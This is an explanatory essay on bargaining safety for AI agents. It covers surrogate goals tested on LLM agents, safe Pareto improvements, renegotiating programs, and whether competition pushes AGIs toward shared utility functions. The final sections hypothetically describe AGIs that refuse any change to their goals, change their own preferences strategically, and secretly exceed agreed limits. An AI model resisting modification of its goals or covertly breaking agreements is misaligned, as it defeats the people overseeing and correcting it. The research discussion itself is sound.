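In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to produce this behaviour in agents based on language models. In one of their examples, Alice threatens to spend $100 on negative advertising about Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob's agent should respond the same way if she instead threatens to burn $100. Carrying out either threat would cost her $100, but burning the money wouldn't hurt Bob.

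One study tested four methods on 101 scenarios, each with an original threat and an equally costly surrogate threat. The first method simply told the model to adopt the surrogate goal. The second trained it to respond the same way to both threats. The third used three separate prompts. The model first decided whether a message contained a surrogate threat, then rewrote any such threat as the original kind, and then responded to the rewritten message without seeing any mention of surrogate goals. The fourth method added training for the rewriting step.

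Training and a three-step method were about equally good at making the model respond to surrogate threats as it would to ordinary ones, and both did much better than simple instructions. The three-step method had the fewest side effects because the model responded normally to messages without a surrogate threat. Oesterheld and colleagues did all their training on GPT-3.5, an old model by 2026. They tested whether the model responds consistently, but not whether a real threatener would believe in the surrogate goal and threaten that instead.

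They also point out that if the agent cares equally about both threats, and both require the same resources from Alice, she has no reason to prefer the harmless one. She might choose the original threat half the time, and the surrogate goal would then prevent only half the expected damage. The agent could be slightly less willing to give in to the original threat, but this would change how it dealt with threateners who had never heard of the surrogate goal.

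### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are a special case of safe Pareto improvements. An outcome is a Pareto improvement on another if it makes at least one party better off and none worse off. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) consider people who send representatives to play a game for them. By default, each person would tell her representative to play as well as possible. Oesterheld and Conitzer ask whether the people could jointly give different instructions, possibly including different utilities, and be certain that nobody would be worse off than under the default.

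*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) defines safe Pareto improvements formally. Let G be the original game and G′ the game with new instructions. An outcome correspondence matches each outcome of G with the outcomes that could occur if the representatives played G′ instead. G′ is a safe Pareto improvement on G if some correspondence guarantees that nobody does worse in G′ than they would have in G, and that at least one possible outcome becomes strictly better for someone.

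The chicken game shows how such a guarantee can work. Suppose A and B send representatives and agree that any fight will be replaced by a harmless contest that costs each side $10. They tell the representatives to regard the contest as just as bad as a loss of $100. From the representatives' point of view, the new game is identical to the old one except for the names of the outcomes. If they play games with the same structure in the same way, the contest will occur exactly when they would have fought:

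| Outcome in the original game | Outcome with the new instructions | Gain for each side |
|---|---|---|
| Both yield: 50, 50 | Both yield: 50, 50 | $0 |
| One insists: 80, 20 | One insists: 80, 20 | $0 |
| Fight: −100, −100 | Contest: −10, −10 | $90 |

Neither side has to predict how often the representatives would have fought. If the chance of a fight was 4%, each side gains $3.60 on average, so each expects $47.60 instead of $44. If the representatives were certain to fight, each side gains $90.

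This result depends on the representatives' altered preferences. If they knew the contest cost only $10 and valued it accordingly, they would have less reason to yield. In the new equilibrium, each would insist half the time, and each side would expect only $35, which is $9 less than before conflict became cheaper.

This reasoning depends on an assumption stated in *Promises Made, Promises Kept* that representatives play two games in corresponding ways if the games have the same structure and no strictly dominated actions, meaning actions that are worse than some other action whatever the other side does. People can therefore sometimes identify an improvement without knowing which equilibrium their representatives will choose. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) builds on this by combining assumed correspondences to infer new ones. For example, a correspondence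 between games G and H and another between H and K imply one between G and K.

The assumption might fail if the representatives realized why they had received new instructions and, knowing that a contest was harmless, insisted more often. The two sides may also disagree about which improvement to choose. For example, they could replace the fight with a contest that cost A $5 and B $15, or with one that cost A $15 and B $5. Both sides prefer either contest to fighting, but A prefers the first and B the second, so they have a new bargaining problem.

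### Programs that renegotiate

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies this problem for players who submit programs that can read each other's code. Each player chooses the program that is best given their beliefs about which program the other will submit. These beliefs may be wrong, so the programs can clash even though both players have chosen sensibly.

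In one example, two people let AI assistants schedule a meeting. The first person gets a payoff of 3 from slot 1 and 1 from slot 2, and the second gets 1 from slot 1 and 3 from slot 2. Slot 3 gives each of them 1, and if the assistants choose different slots, both get 0. Each person thinks that if their own program always chooses their favourite slot, the other's program will probably accept it. Both therefore submit programs of this kind, and no meeting takes place.

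A renegotiation program adds a second stage:

1. It works out what would happen if both sides used their default programs.
2. If the other program also renegotiates, it checks whether both propose the same improvement on that outcome.
3. If they do, it plays its part in the improvement. Otherwise it follows its default program.

Two such programs could agree to replace any clash with slot 3, so that each person gets 1 instead of 0. This is a safe Pareto improvement because the programs keep their defaults in case they can't agree.

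A player might refuse to renegotiate for fear of losing bargaining power. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that players will always prefer some renegotiation program if they are certain that nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate when no agreement results, and if they choose to renegotiate when their expected payoff is the same either way.

Under similar assumptions, DiGiovanni and colleagues' main theorem guarantees each player at least the lowest payoff she could get in any efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if no available alternative is a Pareto improvement on it. In the scheduling example, the guaranteed minimum is 1. The players don't have to agree in advance on a particular improvement, because a player who is willing to accept this minimum never risks a worse deal than she could already have got from an efficient outcome. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show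 that no higher minimum can be guaranteed in general.

In the chicken game, each agent would get at least $20, the amount it gets if it yields while the other insists. They would avoid the fight that costs each of them $100. But this could make the agents bargain harder. If two insisting agents get $20 each, an agent loses nothing by insisting against another insister, and gains $30 by insisting against one that yields. If both agents reason like this when they choose their default programs, they will always insist and get $20 each, which is worse than the $44 they averaged in the original game. The proof that renegotiation is safe compares outcomes for fixed default programs, so it doesn't rule this out.

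The model also assumes that players can read each other's code exactly, recognise a renegotiation program by its form and know that every program will finish running. DiGiovanni and colleagues leave weaker assumptions for later work, but suggest the idea might apply to countries whose climate laws take effect only if other countries pass similar ones.

### Turning hostility to advantage

An agent with a surrogate goal could even benefit, by its original goal, when others carry out their threats. Miller and colleagues describe a paperclip-maximising AGI that expects to meet enemies who will want to harm it. It visibly changes its preferences so that it hates green paperclips, and its enemies then make as many of them as they can. The changed AGI suffers, but by its original utility function the many new paperclips are a gain.

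Baumann proposes a similar scheme in which an agent adopts the goal of preventing an outcome that is ideal under its original utility function. He describes this version as particularly brittle. The agent must somehow avoid working against that outcome when nobody is making threats. Enemies who know why the agent changed its goals might also prefer to destroy ordinary paperclips, if they want to frustrate its original aims as well as its present ones.

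### Would competition make every agent want the same things?

Miller and colleagues argue that strong competition could push many agents towards nearly the same utility function. They describe an environment that meets four conditions:

- Many AGIs compete for resources they need to survive.
- An AGI that is slightly less competitive than its neighbours dies.
- All of them have the same technology.
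- They don't coordinate to reduce competition.

Suppose each AGI devotes a fraction p of its utility function to whatever makes others treat it well, such as loyalty to allies, and the rest to its original aims. Others prefer allies with a higher p, so an AGI with a p of 51% gets more resources than one with 50%. If only those with the most resources survive, each has to set a higher p than its rivals, and p approaches 100%. Miller and colleagues compare this to a famine in which a wizard saves the 70% of a city's people who have mutilated themselves most. Almost everyone either accepts death or mutilates themselves nearly to the point of death.

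This argument assumes that an AGI's survival depends on how its resources compare with its neighbours'. Suppose instead that an AGI gets 60 + 50p units of resources and needs 100 to survive, however much its neighbours have. It can stop at a p of 80% and keep the other 20% of its utility function for its original aims. It would face pressure to raise p further only if its neighbours' success raised the amount it needs.

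The argument also assumes that showing each other what they value is the only way the AGIs can reliably agree to cooperate. If they could instead verify each other's policies, an AGI that wanted only paperclips could adopt the policy of a loyal ally and get the same treatment. Competition would then make the AGIs behave alike without making them want the same things. They might still differ in how they used any spare resources, although competition as fierce as Miller and colleagues describe would leave them few.

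Even when agents have to change their preferences, the best preferences to have may depend on what other agents want. Miller and colleagues give the example of a population of aggressive and passive AGIs. Aggressive AGIs do well against passive ones and very badly against each other, so neither type takes over and competition preserves both utility functions. With the payoffs of the chicken game above, aggressive AGIs that always insist and passive ones that always yield do equally well when 20% of the population is aggressive. Above that share, the passive ones do better.

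Miller and colleagues call convergence possible but not certain, and they describe ways for an agent's original aims to survive. An AGI might refuse from the start any change that would reduce its expected paperclip output. Members of a coalition might each adopt part of the others' aims, so an AGI that gives up some of its concern for paperclips gains partners who now care about them a little. Agents might also agree on a maximum value of p, though each could secretly exceed it when dealing with a single neighbour.

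If agents did converge, they wouldn't necessarily get along. Two agents that both want paperclips to exist share an aim, but two that each want to survive may have to fight over the same resources. Miller and colleagues add that if convergence made cooperation easier, the agents could cooperate to reduce competition, which would remove one of the conditions that had made them converge.
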